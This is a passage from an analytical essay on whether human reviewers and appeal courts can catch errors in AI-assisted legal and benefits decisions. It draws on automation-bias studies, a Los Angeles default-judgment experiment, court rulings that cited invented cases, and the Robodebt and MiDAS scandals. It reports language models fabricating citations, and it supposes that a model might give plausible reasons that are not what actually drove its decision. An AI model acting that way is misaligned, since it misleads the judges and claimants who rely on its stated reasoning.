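Many people fear that a human who must approve a machine's decisions will approve them all, and there is good evidence for this outside the courts. *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* cites a 2012 review of 74 papers that found automation bias to be a "fairly robust and generic effect". *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) describes two forms of it. People fail to act because the system raised no alarm, or they follow its advice despite contradictory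 evidence. London police, for instance, judged a live facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi think this fear is exaggerated for judges. They find no sign in the court studies that judges use the tools as a mental shortcut, and they find it reassuring that the scores' influence declined in Virginia. Advice often has little effect in laboratory studies too. In one they cite, participants changed their prediction in only 7% of cases after seeing the algorithm's recommendation.

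But frequent overrides are weak evidence of effective review, because judges who override often may still reject the wrong recommendations. The judges in the mid-Atlantic city often overrode the recommendations, and most of them still made the results worse. The same reviewer can accept bad advice in one case through automation bias, which lowers c in the formula, and reject good advice in another through misplaced confidence, which raises f.

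Reviewers also think about who will take the blame. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright studied bail judges who received explicit recommendations in some cases but not in others. A recommendation of leniency increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. Albright's explanation is that the recommendation gives judges cover, because if a released defendant commits a crime, the judge can say that the system recommended release. Consistent with this, judges in Virginia told Stevenson and Doleac that releasing a person who reoffends has worse consequences for a judge than jailing a person who would not have reoffended.

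A benefits case manager might face the opposite pressure. If they approve the machine's refusal of Reid's claim and a tribunal later overturns it, they share the blame with the machine, but if they override the refusal and Reid turns out to be lying, they have to explain it alone. They could therefore read every file carefully and still approve too many refusals.

Public attention does not seem to solve the problem. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. The judges returned to their usual behavior shortly afterwards, and defendants' misconduct barely changed during the period.

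The studies of risk scores may also understate how readily people would accept a language model's work. A judge can reject a risk score as easily as follow it. A case manager can approve a draft refusal with one click, but rejecting it means writing and justifying a new decision. Unlike a score, the draft also contains arguments for its conclusion. If one of them is that Reid can walk 200 metres "without significant discomfort", the case manager has to open the medical report to check whether anyone wrote that.

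### The Los Angeles experiment

A recent experiment with the Superior Court of Los Angeles tested people checking a language model's work on real legal files. It concerned default judgments, in which a court rules for the claimant because the other side never responded. Only 6% of defendants in this court's debt collection cases respond, so usually nobody points out that a claim is too old or asks for too much. The court's lawyers have to check for themselves. They handle up to 30,000 requests for default judgments a year and spend an average of four minutes on each.

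Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, first audited 188 cases in which the court had granted a judgment to a company that buys unpaid debts. They found that 4% had defects that should have prevented any judgment, 10% should have ended in a smaller judgment, and 32% had errors that the claimant should have had to correct before getting a judgment.

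They then built an assistant using GPT-4.1, a 2025 model. For each legal requirement, it recommended "satisfied" or "not satisfied", gave a short explanation and linked to the supporting passage in the file. Sixty-six law students received 80 minutes of training and reviewed 12 cases each, with at most 10 minutes per case. The assistant was available for half of the reviews. The right answers came from three independent annotations of each case.

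| Requirement | Students alone | Assistant alone | Students with assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment, and claim brought in time | 78% | 87% | 88% |
| Amount of the debt | 86% | 94% | 95% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% |
| Who has owned the debt | 88% | 92% | 93% |
| Debtor's agreement to the debt | 95% | 96% | 98% |
| Sworn declaration | 97% | 98% | 99% |
| Request matches the original complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% |
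| Average | 88% | 93% | 94% |

The students were more accurate and about a quarter faster with the assistant than without it. That is the relevant comparison for a court that will keep its human reviewers regardless, and the result is encouraging.

The last two columns are the more relevant comparison for deciding whether an AI adjudicator needs a human. Adding a student to the assistant raised average accuracy by only about one percentage point, a gain that Worledge and colleagues did not find statistically significant. On one requirement, the students made the assistant's answers slightly worse.

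The formula helps to explain why the gain was so small. The students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, so c was above 50%. But the overall gain was only one point, so they must also have rejected at least about 3% of its correct recommendations. If those rates stayed the same, review would stop improving accuracy once the assistant's error rate fell below about 5% or 6%. The rate was about 7% in the experiment, and newer models may already be below that threshold. This is a rough calculation from rounded averages, and reviewers might behave differently with a better assistant. But it suggests that the invented figures at the start of this section were not too pessimistic.

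The students sometimes accepted a wrong recommendation on a point that students without the assistant had got right. This happened in only a few cases per requirement, but across the requirements and despite the links to the evidence.

The students were also checking separate, mostly factual points. A draft judgment is harder to check, because the error may be a missing argument or a misread precedent, which can't be found by looking up a single passage. The arbitrators who sign the AI Arbitrator's awards have to check drafts of this kind. An experiment that gave judges or their clerks drafts with known errors would be better evidence of how well these arbitrators catch mistakes.

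### Working conditions that help

In the Los Angeles study, six of a random sample of 92 requests for default judgment had defects that should have prevented any judgment, and the court rejected none of the six on those grounds. Students working without the AI assistant caught 73% of such defects in the cases they reviewed.

The students were novices, but they had an explicit checklist and more time. The timings imply that they spent about six minutes on a typical case, compared with the court's four. Two more minutes on each of 30,000 cases a year would add 1,000 hours, which is less than one full-time job. The students also knew they were in a study, and the experiment did not test the checklist separately, so it is unclear how much each factor contributed to their results. Still, a court that wants fewer wrong judgments could try a checklist and one extra lawyer before buying software.

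Whether reviewers catch errors also depends on what the machine shows them. Green cites several experiments in which explanations of the machine's reasoning made people trust wrong recommendations more. Links to the evidence seem to work better, because the reviewer can check the claim instead of judging how plausible it sounds. In Los Angeles, the assistant helped most with facts that take a long time to find but a few seconds to confirm, such as the date of a last payment.

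Worledge and colleagues also cite an experiment in which 206 law students read legal complaints with different kinds of AI help. Highlighting the important passages cut reading time by 30% with no measured loss of quality. Summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality, which is a reason for caution about systems that have the reviewer start from a summary.

A reviewer can add most where the machine's data are wrong or incomplete. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined about 22,000 decisions by 21 bail magistrates in Houston. Simple formulas could predict most of each magistrate's decisions. The researchers read the records for a sample of the decisions that no good formula could predict. Every one involved an error in the data, charges from outside the county, or a detail of the case missing from the database. This doesn't prove that the magistrates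 were right to depart from their usual pattern, but it shows where a person had information that a machine working from the same database would have lacked.

In the Houston study, different magistrates ruled the same way on similar cases only about 55% of the time, while a magistrate's rulings matched their own past decisions 76% of the time. If reviewers differ that much, whether the machine's decision is overridden may depend mainly on who reviews it.

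According to Green, automation bias persists even after reviewers receive training and explicit instructions to verify the system's output. A department could instead ask case managers to record their own view of a claim before they see the draft. This would show how often the draft changes their minds, but they would have to read the whole file first, which would use up much of the time the machine was supposed to save.

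### What is the human there to do?

Green surveyed 41 laws and policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, a restriction an agency can avoid by having someone click "approve". Seven ask for "meaningful" human involvement, but none defines the term precisely. Green argues that nearly all the evidence contradicts the assumption behind these rules that people can reliably correct an algorithm.

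If that is right, the rules may be harmful as well as ineffective. A department can buy a doubtful system, put an official at the end of the process and assure the public that a person makes every decision. When the system goes wrong, the blame falls on the official who approved the result, not the managers who bought it. Green adds that a department should improve or stop using a system so unreliable that officials must keep overruling it. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* gives some support to the worry about false comfort. It reports strong evidence that people accept AI more readily when a human is involved, but only limited evidence that the human makes it safer.

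Green's account of the evidence is probably a little too pessimistic. Some reviewers help, including the best tenth of the bail judges. Green also acknowledges that child welfare staff in Pennsylvania overrode many of their algorithm's errors. Some of the "harmful" overrides Green describes involved judges detaining more people than the tool advised. Whether that is harmful depends partly on how much risk a court should accept.

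Green's proposed remedy does not depend on that pessimistic view. It would require an agency to justify in writing why it should use an algorithm at all, with evidence that its human reviewers improve the decisions, and to let the public examine and approve that justification before the system was used. The Los Angeles court could offer its experiment as initial evidence. The American Arbitration Association would have to show how often its arbitrators change the AI Arbitrator's drafts, and whether the changes improve them.

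Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, list several jobs besides correcting errors that lawmakers may want a human to do. The human may be there to take over when the system breaks down, make a decision seem legitimate, protect people's dignity, take responsibility or slow things down. They argue that lawmakers should say which job they mean, because each requires different skills and powers. For example, someone who is there to treat Reid with respect needs time to talk to her, while someone who is there to stop a runaway system needs an off switch and should be watching thousands of cases rather than one.

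The European Union's AI Act requires competent and properly supported people to oversee high-risk systems. In *Judges-in-the-loop?*, Banks (2026) finds that this job is too big for the judges who use a system to do alone, though courts may be tempted to give it to them because they already look at each output. Banks proposes involving judges in another way. *From human-in-the-loop to institutional oversight* (2026) similarly argues for dedicated oversight bodies, partly because judges may not have full control over the systems they use.

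A body of this kind could see patterns that no individual reviewer can, such as a sudden jump in refusals across all the files. It could also measure e, c and f instead of guessing them. To do this, it would need independent people to decide a random sample of claims without seeing the machine's drafts. With an error rate of 1%, a sample of 1,000 files would contain only about ten errors, too few to show how well case managers catch them. The body could therefore add fictional claims with deliberate mistakes to their queues, as airports test baggage screeners with images of weapons. It would soon learn which case managers improve on the machine, and the department could give those people the difficult files.

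## Can appeal courts catch and correct AI-made rulings?

An appeal has a great advantage over human sign-off because the person appealing has lost and badly wants to find a mistake. Anna Reid will read her own medical report, which a case manager with a queue of drafts may never open. But her efforts won't help much if the higher court cannot see how the decision was made, or trusts it for reasons that don't apply to a machine.

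### What an appeal needs from the first decision

Appeal judges were not at the first hearing, so they need a record of it: the documents, the rulings and usually a transcript of what the witnesses said. They also need the first judge's reasons. If a judgment states which facts the judge accepted and which rule the judge applied, the loser can point to any step that went wrong.

Lord Sales, a UK Supreme Court justice, explains in his lecture *Judicial Review Methodology in the Automated State* (2024) that British public bodies have no general duty to give reasons for their decisions. Statutes impose the duty for some decisions, and courts infer it where a decision resembles a court's or where fairness requires it. For example, the House of Lords held that a Home Secretary who fixed how long a prisoner must serve had to show "how his mind is working".

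The appeal judges must then decide how far to trust the first decision. American appeal courts decide questions of law afresh (de novo), but they usually defer to the trial court on the facts and on what evidence to allow. *Rethinking Appellate Review in the Age of AI-Assisted Judicial Decisions*, by the Louisiana appeal judge Schlegel, says the usual justification for deferring is that the trial judge managed the trial and could assess the witnesses. Schlegel doubts that this holds when an AI system did the assessing.

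Suppose a trial judge has to decide whether a steel delivery was late, and believes a loading-dock worker over the delivery note. An appeal court would probably leave that finding alone, because the judge watched the worker answer questions. But if the judge pasted the transcript into a language model and adopted its assessment of the worker's honesty, the finding would rest on a transcript that the appeal court can also read, so the court would no longer have that reason to defer.

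This matters much less for questions of law. An appeal court can correct a misreading of a statute without knowing whether a person or a model made it. In Reid's case, though, the Upper Tribunal looks only for legal mistakes. If the panel below relied on a model's summary of her file to find that she can walk 200 metres, the Upper Tribunal would probably never reopen that finding.

### Who appeals

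Tribunals overturned 65% of the PIP decisions that reached a hearing between 2021 and 2025, but that is not the officials' error rate. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, which raises the figure. The department concedes some appeals before a hearing, presumably the ones it most expects to lose, which lowers the figure. A panel can also hear new evidence, so it may overturn a decision that was reasonable given what the official had.

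The share of all first decisions that appeals change is a better measure of what they achieve. Claimants appealed 7% of first decisions. The department conceded 19% of those appeals, or roughly 1.3% of all first decisions, and hearings overturned another 3%. Appeals therefore changed about 4% overall. That isn't the error rate either, since nobody re-examined unchallenged refusals.

The unusual mix of cases does make the reviewer's job easier. In the earlier invented example, the machine gets 400 of 10,000 claims wrong, and the case manager corrects 40% of its errors but makes 3% of its right answers wrong. When the case manager had to approve every draft, the number of errors rose from 400 to 528. Suppose instead that the machine's decisions take effect and the same case manager sees only appeals. If all 400 errors are wrongful refusals, and 200 of those claimants appeal along with 500 people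 whom the machine rightly refused, the case manager reviews 700 cases. The case manager corrects 80 errors and introduces 15, so the total falls from 400 to 335.

The reviewer is no more skilled than before, but the claimants have done much of the searching for errors. The 200 people with good claims who never appealed do not benefit.

### Rulings that cited invented cases

Courts have recently dealt with several rulings that AI systems appear to have helped write. In August 2025 a Quebec arbitrator dismissed a claim for about C$1,225,000 brought against the province's health authority by an accommodation provider for adults and the association that represented it. According to Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec*, they had waited nearly three years to raise the dispute, and their contract allowed 90 days.

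The claimants asked the Quebec Superior Court to annul the award, arguing first that a contract could not shorten the three years that the law allows for such claims. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* explains that the court rejected this argument because an error of law is not a ground for annulling an award. The claimants also argued that AI had written the award. Every article and case that the arbitrator relied on turned out not to exist, and the court annulled the award for that reason in April 2026.

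The court inferred from the citations that the arbitrator had delegated his decision. Excerpts published by the Canadian lawyer Barry Sookman show that it did so without expert evidence, since it only had to find delegation more likely than not. The inference is open to doubt, because an invented citation proves that nobody looked it up but is much weaker evidence of who decided the case. The arbitrator told *Global Arbitration Review* that he had decided the case and drafted the award himself, and had then asked a legal AI tool to add authorities, which he did not check. If that is true, he was careless but did not delegate the decision.

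In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), a wife appealed a Georgia trial court's refusal to reopen her divorce. She had moved to Texas, and she said her husband had not tried hard enough to find her before giving notice by publication. Judge Watkins wrote that the husband's lawyer appeared to have drafted the trial court's order, which cited two fictitious cases. When the wife pointed out the fictitious cases on appeal, the lawyer filed a brief in which 11 of the 15 citations were fictitious or irrelevant.

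Because there was no transcript of the first hearing, a Georgia appeal court would normally have presumed that the trial judge had followed the law, but the invented cases in the judge's order rebutted that presumption. The court said it could not meaningfully review the order, so it required a new hearing and fined the lawyer $2,500, the most the law allowed. It made no finding about who, or what, had put the cases in the order.

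The fullest discussion comes from a South African case in which a divorced father wanted to move two children from a private school to a cheaper public one. An acting (temporary) judge ruled against him, refused him permission to appeal, and ordered that the children stay at the private school while he tried a higher court. He had an automatic right to appeal against this order. Shortly before the hearing, his lawyers sent the three appeal judges a list of discrepancies in the acting judge's citations.

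In *FJL v TGO* (2026), two of the three judges upheld the order and declined to discuss AI, in a majority judgment by Judge Wright. Justice Ingrid Opperman agreed with the result but wrote separately. She counted 11 discrepancies, though her table has 12 entries. Several real cases had the wrong reference, some quotations included sentences from other judgments, and one case that the acting judge cited in five paragraphs does not exist.

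Opperman thought AI was the most plausible explanation for the nonexistent case. She did not find that the acting judge had used it, because the proper professional body still had to hear him. But she wrote that judicial authority "must remain human, accountable and transparent", and that a ruling whose true author was a machine would have breached the father's constitutional right to have a court decide his dispute. She then decided the question afresh using real authorities and reached the same result as the acting judge.

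A ruling that relies on an invented case may also reach the wrong result. Broughton (2026), in *South Africa*, reports that a labour commissioner relied on a nonexistent judgment when he let six former Post Office employees pursue unfair dismissal claims. Johannesburg's Labour Court held that his ruling was void because the Post Office was in business rescue, a form of insolvency protection that barred the claims.

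An appeal can also miss invented citations. In August 2024 an Indian tribunal cited six authorities when it opened insolvency proceedings against a company that had guaranteed a loan. According to the Supreme Court of India's judgment in *Pooja Ramesh Singh v. Jammu and Kashmir Bank Ltd* (2026), three of them did not exist, and the tribunal had attributed invented paragraphs to the other three. The appeal tribunal repeated all six in its judgment and upheld the order. The lawyer for one of the company's directors pointed out the fabrications to the Supreme Court, which set both rulings aside in July 2026.

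Two US federal judges withdrew their own orders before any appeal court was involved. Wingate (2025), a judge in Mississippi, explained in a letter that a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity to help draft an order, which went out on 20 July 2025 without the usual checks. The defendants pointed out errors, and he replaced the order three days later. Neals (2025), a judge in New Jersey, withdrew an opinion after defence lawyers wrote to him about mistakes in it. An intern had used ChatGPT for the research, which the judge's own policy prohibited.

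In nearly all these cases, the opposing side found the errors. The higher courts corrected them well once somebody complained, but there is little sign that they would have noticed them on their own. Reid may have no lawyer and may not know how to look up a precedent. If the department's reply to her appeal also came from a language model, as the brief in Georgia may have, the invented law could appear at both levels with nobody to challenge it.

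### What should happen to the ruling?

Courts have disagreed about how much an invented case should matter. India's Supreme Court was the strictest, saying that a ruling with even "an iota" of hallucinated precedent is no decision at all, whether or not the precedent affected the outcome. The Quebec court considered how central the false authorities were and whether they had probably affected the result. It added that a court hearing an ordinary appeal might uphold such a ruling if it contained no error. Mayer Brown expects English courts to demand even more of a party challenging an arbitration award, who must show "substantial injustice" and could fail if the outcome would have been the same.

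The Indian rule is clear and gives judges a strong reason to check their drafts. But it would also let a losing party with a bad case search the footnotes for grounds to start again, and the delay would hurt the winner. Under that rule, the South African children might have faced more litigation over an order that all three appeal judges thought correct.

Opperman's approach seems better. She protected the parties by replacing the bad reasoning with good reasoning, and dealt with the acting judge separately. *The Honourable Mr Justice Claude* (Milo, 2026) reports that she sent her judgment to the Legal Practice Council, which can investigate him for misconduct. India's Supreme Court had warned in March that a trial judge's reliance on fake judgments may be misconduct as well as legal error, according to LiveLaw's *Supreme Court Flags Trial Court Citing “AI-Generated Fake Judgments”, Terms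 It Misconduct* (2026). But an appeal court can only redo a decision if it has the evidence. The Georgia court had no transcript, so it had to order a new hearing.

A losing party generally cannot sue the judge. In August 2026, a federal court in Nevada dismissed a lawsuit by T. Matthew Phillips, who alleged that a state judge had "relied wholly" on AI (quoted in Berman, 2026, *Absolute Judicial Immunity Applies Even IF a Judge’s Decision Was “Wholly” Made*). Phillips argued that judicial immunity did not apply because a ruling made without human judgment was not a judicial act.

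According to Tom's Hardware's *Judge allegedly outsourced entire ruling to AI and still can't be sued*, the court rejected this because deciding a pending case is a normal part of a judge's job. It did not decide whether the judge had used AI or whether the law would allow it. The result is unsurprising, since immunity covers even malicious rulings, and a judge who feared a lawsuit from every loser could hardly be independent. But one traditional justification for immunity is that appeals can correct bad rulings, and that justification is weaker if appeals cannot detect that a judge delegated a decision.

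### When the cases are real

Invented citations are an unusually easy clue to check, because anyone with access to a legal database can look them up in minutes. They are still common, and *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) had listed 100 confirmed or suspected UK cases by 28 October 2026. But they will become rarer as models improve.

Suppose a model writes a ruling with ten citations and invents each one with probability h, independently of the others. The chance that the ruling contains at least one fake is

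1 − (1 − h)¹⁰

The chance is about 65% if h is 10%, about 10% if h is 1%, and 1% if h is 0.1%. These rates are invented, but they show how quickly the evidence would disappear as h falls.

Better checking will also remove the main evidence that a judge has delegated a decision. Wingate now has a second clerk review every draft, and his staff attach a printed copy of each case it cites. These precautions are sensible and protect the parties from invented law, but a ruling written entirely by a model would pass them as long as the cases it cited were real.

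Milo describes an older case that involved no false citations. As a trainee in 1999, Milo wrote the first draft of an arbitration award, following the arbitrator's views and directions. The losing company found out from the arbitrator's detailed bill and went to court. South Africa's Supreme Court of Appeal upheld the award because the parties had agreed that the arbitrator could have such help. It said the test was whether the arbitrator had "exercised his own judgment", which nobody could have determined by reading the award. A judge's use of a chatbot does not appear on an itemised bill, though the software may keep a log.

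A model that no longer invents cases will probably make fewer other mistakes, and an appeal court can still correct its errors of law. But the mistakes that remain would tend to be ones that appeals are bad at catching, such as a fact missing from a summary or a witness whom the model wrongly disbelieved.

Both courts might also use the same model, which could make appeals less likely to catch its mistakes. Suppose a trial judge's model misreads a contract in 5% of cases, and appeal judges working without the model would miss a fifth of those mistakes. Then 1% of cases would end with the wrong reading. If the appeal judges use the same model to check the ruling, it may well repeat the mistake, and the figure could stay close to 5%.

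### Review from scratch

Schlegel proposes extending de novo review to every part of an AI-assisted decision, including the facts, the evidence and the damages. He argues mainly that nobody can see how the model weighed the evidence or inspect its training data for bias. "Why would we ever give deference to a bot?" he asks. He accepts that this would give appeal courts more work and could slow cases down.

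The extra work might be acceptable for serious cases. A bigger problem is that the rule applies only if the appeal court knows the trial judge used AI, and it gives judges a reason not to disclose it. A judge who admits to using a model loses the usual deference, and the appeal court reviews the whole decision afresh.

"AI-assisted" is also a broad term. Wingate and Neals both note that even their citation-checking software now includes AI. If using such software were enough for the rule to apply, appeal courts would soon be reviewing nearly everything from scratch. The rule would have to depend on what the AI did. It could apply, for instance, when a model assessed a witness's credibility or proposed the amount of damages, but not when it corrected grammar.

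Reading a transcript afresh doesn't put the appeal judges in a better position than the model either, because they still haven't seen the worker from the loading dock. If what a person notices in a witness matters, somebody has to hear the witness again, as Reid's tribunal would. Courts defer to trial judges because they think trial judges are well placed to be right, so one possible answer to Schlegel's question is that a model could earn some deference if independent tests showed that it read delivery notes more accurately than judges do. No such tests seem to exist yet for disputed facts, so Schlegel is right about those for now.

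US federal agencies face a similar problem. In *Judicial Review of Commissioner HAL 9000*, Leis (2023) points out that the law on reviewing agency decisions dates from 1946, and that courts cannot evaluate an AI's "reasoned decisionmaking" the way they evaluate an agency judge's. Leis argues that courts will have to develop a new standard for reviewing an AI adjudicator's findings of fact unless Congress rewrites the law.

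Sales suggests a more graduated approach for judicial review, where a British court does not normally decide the merits. The more opaque the system behind a decision, the more closely courts could scrutinise it. If a public body cannot explain how its system works, they might presume that the decision was unlawful and require a human official to make it again. Unlike Schlegel's rule, this would give a department a reason to buy software it can explain. A claimant would also not have to prove a fault in a system that only the department can inspect.

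### Telling the parties

Any of these rules would work better if judges had to disclose how they had used AI. At present, disclosure is often optional. Interim guidance for the US federal courts suggests only that users consider "whether the use of AI should be disclosed", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee. Wingate and Neals explained the role of AI in letters of October 2025, about three months after they withdrew the orders, when the committee's chairman had asked about it. Both had removed the faulty versions from public view so that nobody would cite them by mistake. The courts kept copies, but an appeal judge or a researcher needs to see the faulty versions to learn what went wrong.

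A duty to disclose would not catch everyone. The intern in New Jersey ignored an outright ban and would probably have ignored a disclosure rule too. The losing party would also learn little from a line such as "AI assisted with this judgment". Keeping the instructions given to the model, its drafts and the judge's changes would be more useful. Sales notes that designers can build automated systems to leave a good audit trail, which could make the systems easier to review than a person in that respect.

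Judges would object that their deliberations are confidential, and the Quebec court treated that confidentiality as a reason for arbitrators not to delegate their drafting. One compromise would be to seal the log and let only an appeal court open it, if the loser has shown some reason for suspicion. But a loser faced with a polished ruling and real citations may have no grounds for suspicion, so the court could also open a random sample of logs.

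### Whose reasons are they?

De Oliveira thinks it is not enough for an appeal court to know that a model wrote a ruling and to have its reasons in full. In the abstract published in Legal Theory Blog's *De Oliveira on the AI Judge and the Future of Judicial Power* (2026), he argues that a court's power to bind people depends on reasons about the particular case that a human judge "has authored and can defend". He says an AI system cannot supply such reasons, however accurate it is overall, because its output reflects correlations in its data.

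This describes a risk score well, because a score of 7 out of 10 gives a defendant almost nothing to dispute. It describes language models less well, since a model can write that Reid's medical report contradicts her form and cite the page. An appeal court can check whether that is true and whether it justifies the refusal, as it would with a judge's reasons. De Oliveira could answer that nobody vouches for the model's statement. But a judge who checked the reasoning and adopted it would vouch for it, and judges already adopt drafts by their clerks.

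The harder problem, which Posner raised in his lecture, is that a model's stated reasons may not be what produced the result. A model might refuse Reid's claim because of the way she writes, then give a plausible explanation based on her medical report. Courts have a partial defence against the same problem in human decisions. Sales explains that they usually resist new reasons offered by a public body after its decision has been challenged, because even an honest official may fit the explanation to the challenge.

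Sales thinks courts could in principle be more flexible about reasons an automated system gives after its decision, since a fast system may be unable to give them at the time, though courts should still examine them carefully. That is sensible for a risk score. Courts should probably be stricter about late reasons from a language model than from a person, because a model can write reasons in seconds, which leaves no excuse for delay, and can defend the opposite result just as fluently.

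A court can, however, test a machine in a way it could never test a judge, by having an expert run Reid's file through the same model many times, changing only her name, age or spelling. If better spelling turned the refusals into awards, the paragraph about the medical report would not be the real explanation. Sales expects challenges to automated decisions to need more expert evidence than British judicial review usually allows, and this test would be a good use of it. The expert would need the exact version of the model, its instructions and everything it was given about Reid. If the department had replaced the model since her refusal, it might no longer be able to provide them.

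## What happens when agencies automate decisions and leave correction to appeals?

Testing the model on Reid's file would help only people who appeal, and most people don't. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agency's software makes 10,000 wrong decisions, that 5% of the people affected appeal, and that 70% of those appeals succeed. The number of decisions corrected is

10,000 × 0.05 × 0.70 = 350

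and the other 9,650 stand.

A better tribunal would barely change this, because even if all 500 appeals succeeded, 9,500 wrong decisions would still stand. Doubling the number of appeals would help more, correcting 700 errors at a 70% success rate. But to correct half of the errors at that rate, about 71% of the people affected would have to appeal.

This arithmetic assumes that each appeal corrects one case. If all 10,000 errors come from the same fault, one successful appeal could in principle correct them all, as long as the agency had to apply the ruling to everyone. In three scandals, in Australia, Michigan and the Netherlands, correction on that scale took years. None involved modern AI. The Australian and Michigan systems applied fairly simple rules, the Dutch one gave claims a risk score, and people designed, approved and defended all three. These scandals are good evidence of how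 institutions respond when a computer makes the same mistake thousands of times, though not of how often a language model would be wrong.

### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019 the Australian government used an automated scheme, nicknamed Robodebt, to recover welfare benefits it thought it had overpaid. The benefits depended on a person's earnings each fortnight, but the tax office had only totals for longer periods. The software therefore divided each total evenly across the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported.

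Suppose a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and claims benefit for the other 13 fortnights of the year. She reports her earnings correctly. If the tax record covers the whole year, averaging spreads her A$13,000 evenly across all 26 fortnights, and the software counts A$500 as undeclared income in each fortnight she was on benefit. An analysis on the blog Austaxpolicy found that very few recipients with earnings had a stable income over the year, so mistakes like this were bound to be common.

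Kyrou (2024) explains in *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* that, before Robodebt, a compliance officer looked at the files with the largest discrepancies and could ask the employer for details. Automation removed this check, and the recipient had to disprove the computer's figure. If she didn't reply, or the department found her explanation unsatisfactory, it assumed she owed the money and added a 10% "recovery fee". It could then take the debt out of her benefit or tax refund.

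The Australian government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026). *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (Carney, 2026) gives a higher count of 526,000 people and 794,000 debts.

Officials could have stopped the scheme before it started. In late 2014 government lawyers advised that the law required officials to use actual fortnightly income, not an average. But the proposal to Cabinet, which promised to save A$1.7 billion over five years, did not mention averaging. It falsely said that the way officials assessed income would not change.

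Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal had the next chance to stop it. The tribunal was independent and decided cases afresh, much as Reid's tribunal does. In March 2017 one member, the law professor Terry Carney, ruled that an average could not prove what somebody had earned in a particular fortnight, so there was no debt in law. Carney had asked the department to address specific legal questions and invited it to the hearing, but it sent nobody, and its written submissions did not deal with whether averaging was lawful.

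Kyrou reports that the tribunal questioned averaging in 431 decisions between 2016 and 2022 and accepted it in about 114. But a ruling at the tribunal's first tier settled only that one case. The hearings were private and the tribunal did not publish the decisions, so the next claimant would probably never hear of them. The department never appealed to the second tier, where the result would usually have been public. Its lawyers found no legal error in Carney's ruling, yet it went on averaging other claimants' income, arguing that not every tribunal member had rejected the method. In May 2018 an internal recommendation advised against challenging one ruling because this would put averaging "squarely into the public arena".

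The 114 decisions in the department's favour gave its position weak support. According to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*, the royal commission that later investigated the scheme found that those decisions had not considered the relevant law, as Carney's ruling had. If a department can choose which rulings to follow, a few careless decisions in its favour are enough for it to claim support.

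Information was also poorly shared within the department. The official in charge of its internal reviews told the royal commission that she had never read a key 2017 ruling against the scheme, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023). The royal commission also found that nobody had told the head of the department about the adverse rulings. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, examined Robodebt in 2017 but omitted doubts about its legality from the published report. In March 2026, Australia's anti-corruption commission found that a senior official had intentionally misled that investigation, according to independent MP Kate Chaney's statement *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026).

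Carney ruled against the scheme four more times in 2017. That September, the government let Carney's appointment lapse after almost 40 years of service. The royal commission did not find enough evidence that the government was trying to avoid scrutiny. Still, a tribunal member who depends on the government for reappointment is less secure than a juror who serves once.

That left the courts, which the department tried to avoid. When Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court, the department dropped the debt in 2019 and so avoided a ruling on averaging, according to InDaily's *Department ignored legal advice on robodebt* (2022). In November 2019 the government conceded a second case, *Amato v Commonwealth*, and the court declared the debt unlawful. Averaging stopped that month, more than two and a half years after Carney's first ruling.

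Carney calculates that only about one Robodebt decision in 2,000 reached the tribunal. Kyrou's count of 545 rulings would make it about one in 1,500, but either figure is far below the 5% in the invented example. The tribunal had independence, enough information and full authority over each debt it reviewed, but few debts came before it, and it had no power over the method that produced them.

### MiDAS

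In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency started using a system called MiDAS to look for fraud. One of its methods, much like Robodebt's, was to take the wages an employer had reported for a quarter and spread them evenly over the weeks. When the result did not match what a claimant had reported, MiDAS sent an online questionnaire that asked, among other things, whether the claimant had lied on purpose. It treated anyone who failed to answer within ten days as a fraudster. Many of these people had found work and no longer checked their accounts. Some first learned of the accusation when the state took their tax refund, after the 30 days for an appeal had passed.

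The state then demanded about five times the original benefit (Pasquale, *Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI*, 2021). Huq's *Psyche* essay, *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do*, reports that the agency's revenue from these demands rose from $3 million to $69 million. Agencies have little reason to look for false accusations when they earn money from them.

A later review covered 40,195 fraud findings that MiDAS had made by itself, and roughly 85% of them were false. Pasquale's figure of 93% seems to come from an earlier review of about 22,000 of the cases. When agency staff had some part in the finding, about 44% were false. If the two groups of cases were comparable, staff involvement cut the error rate by nearly half, but the remaining errors were still too common for it to be much of a safeguard.

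The agency stopped making fraud findings without human review in August 2015, a few months after lawyers sued it in federal court. Compensation took much longer. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court held 4–3 that claimants could seek damages from the state for taking their money without due process. The state then agreed to pay $20 million, and a court gave final approval in January 2024, more than eight years after the claimants sued.

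### The Dutch childcare-benefits affair

Thousands of Dutch parents appealed against demands to repay childcare benefit, and the courts ruled against them. The Dutch tax authority paid parents an advance towards childcare costs. If a parent could not document part of the cost, or had not paid all of a small personal contribution, the authority demanded the whole year's benefit back, which could mean tens of thousands of euros. From 2013 a risk model helped to choose which claims officials would check. Its score depended partly on whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, and the officials who checked the selected claims could not see why a score was high.

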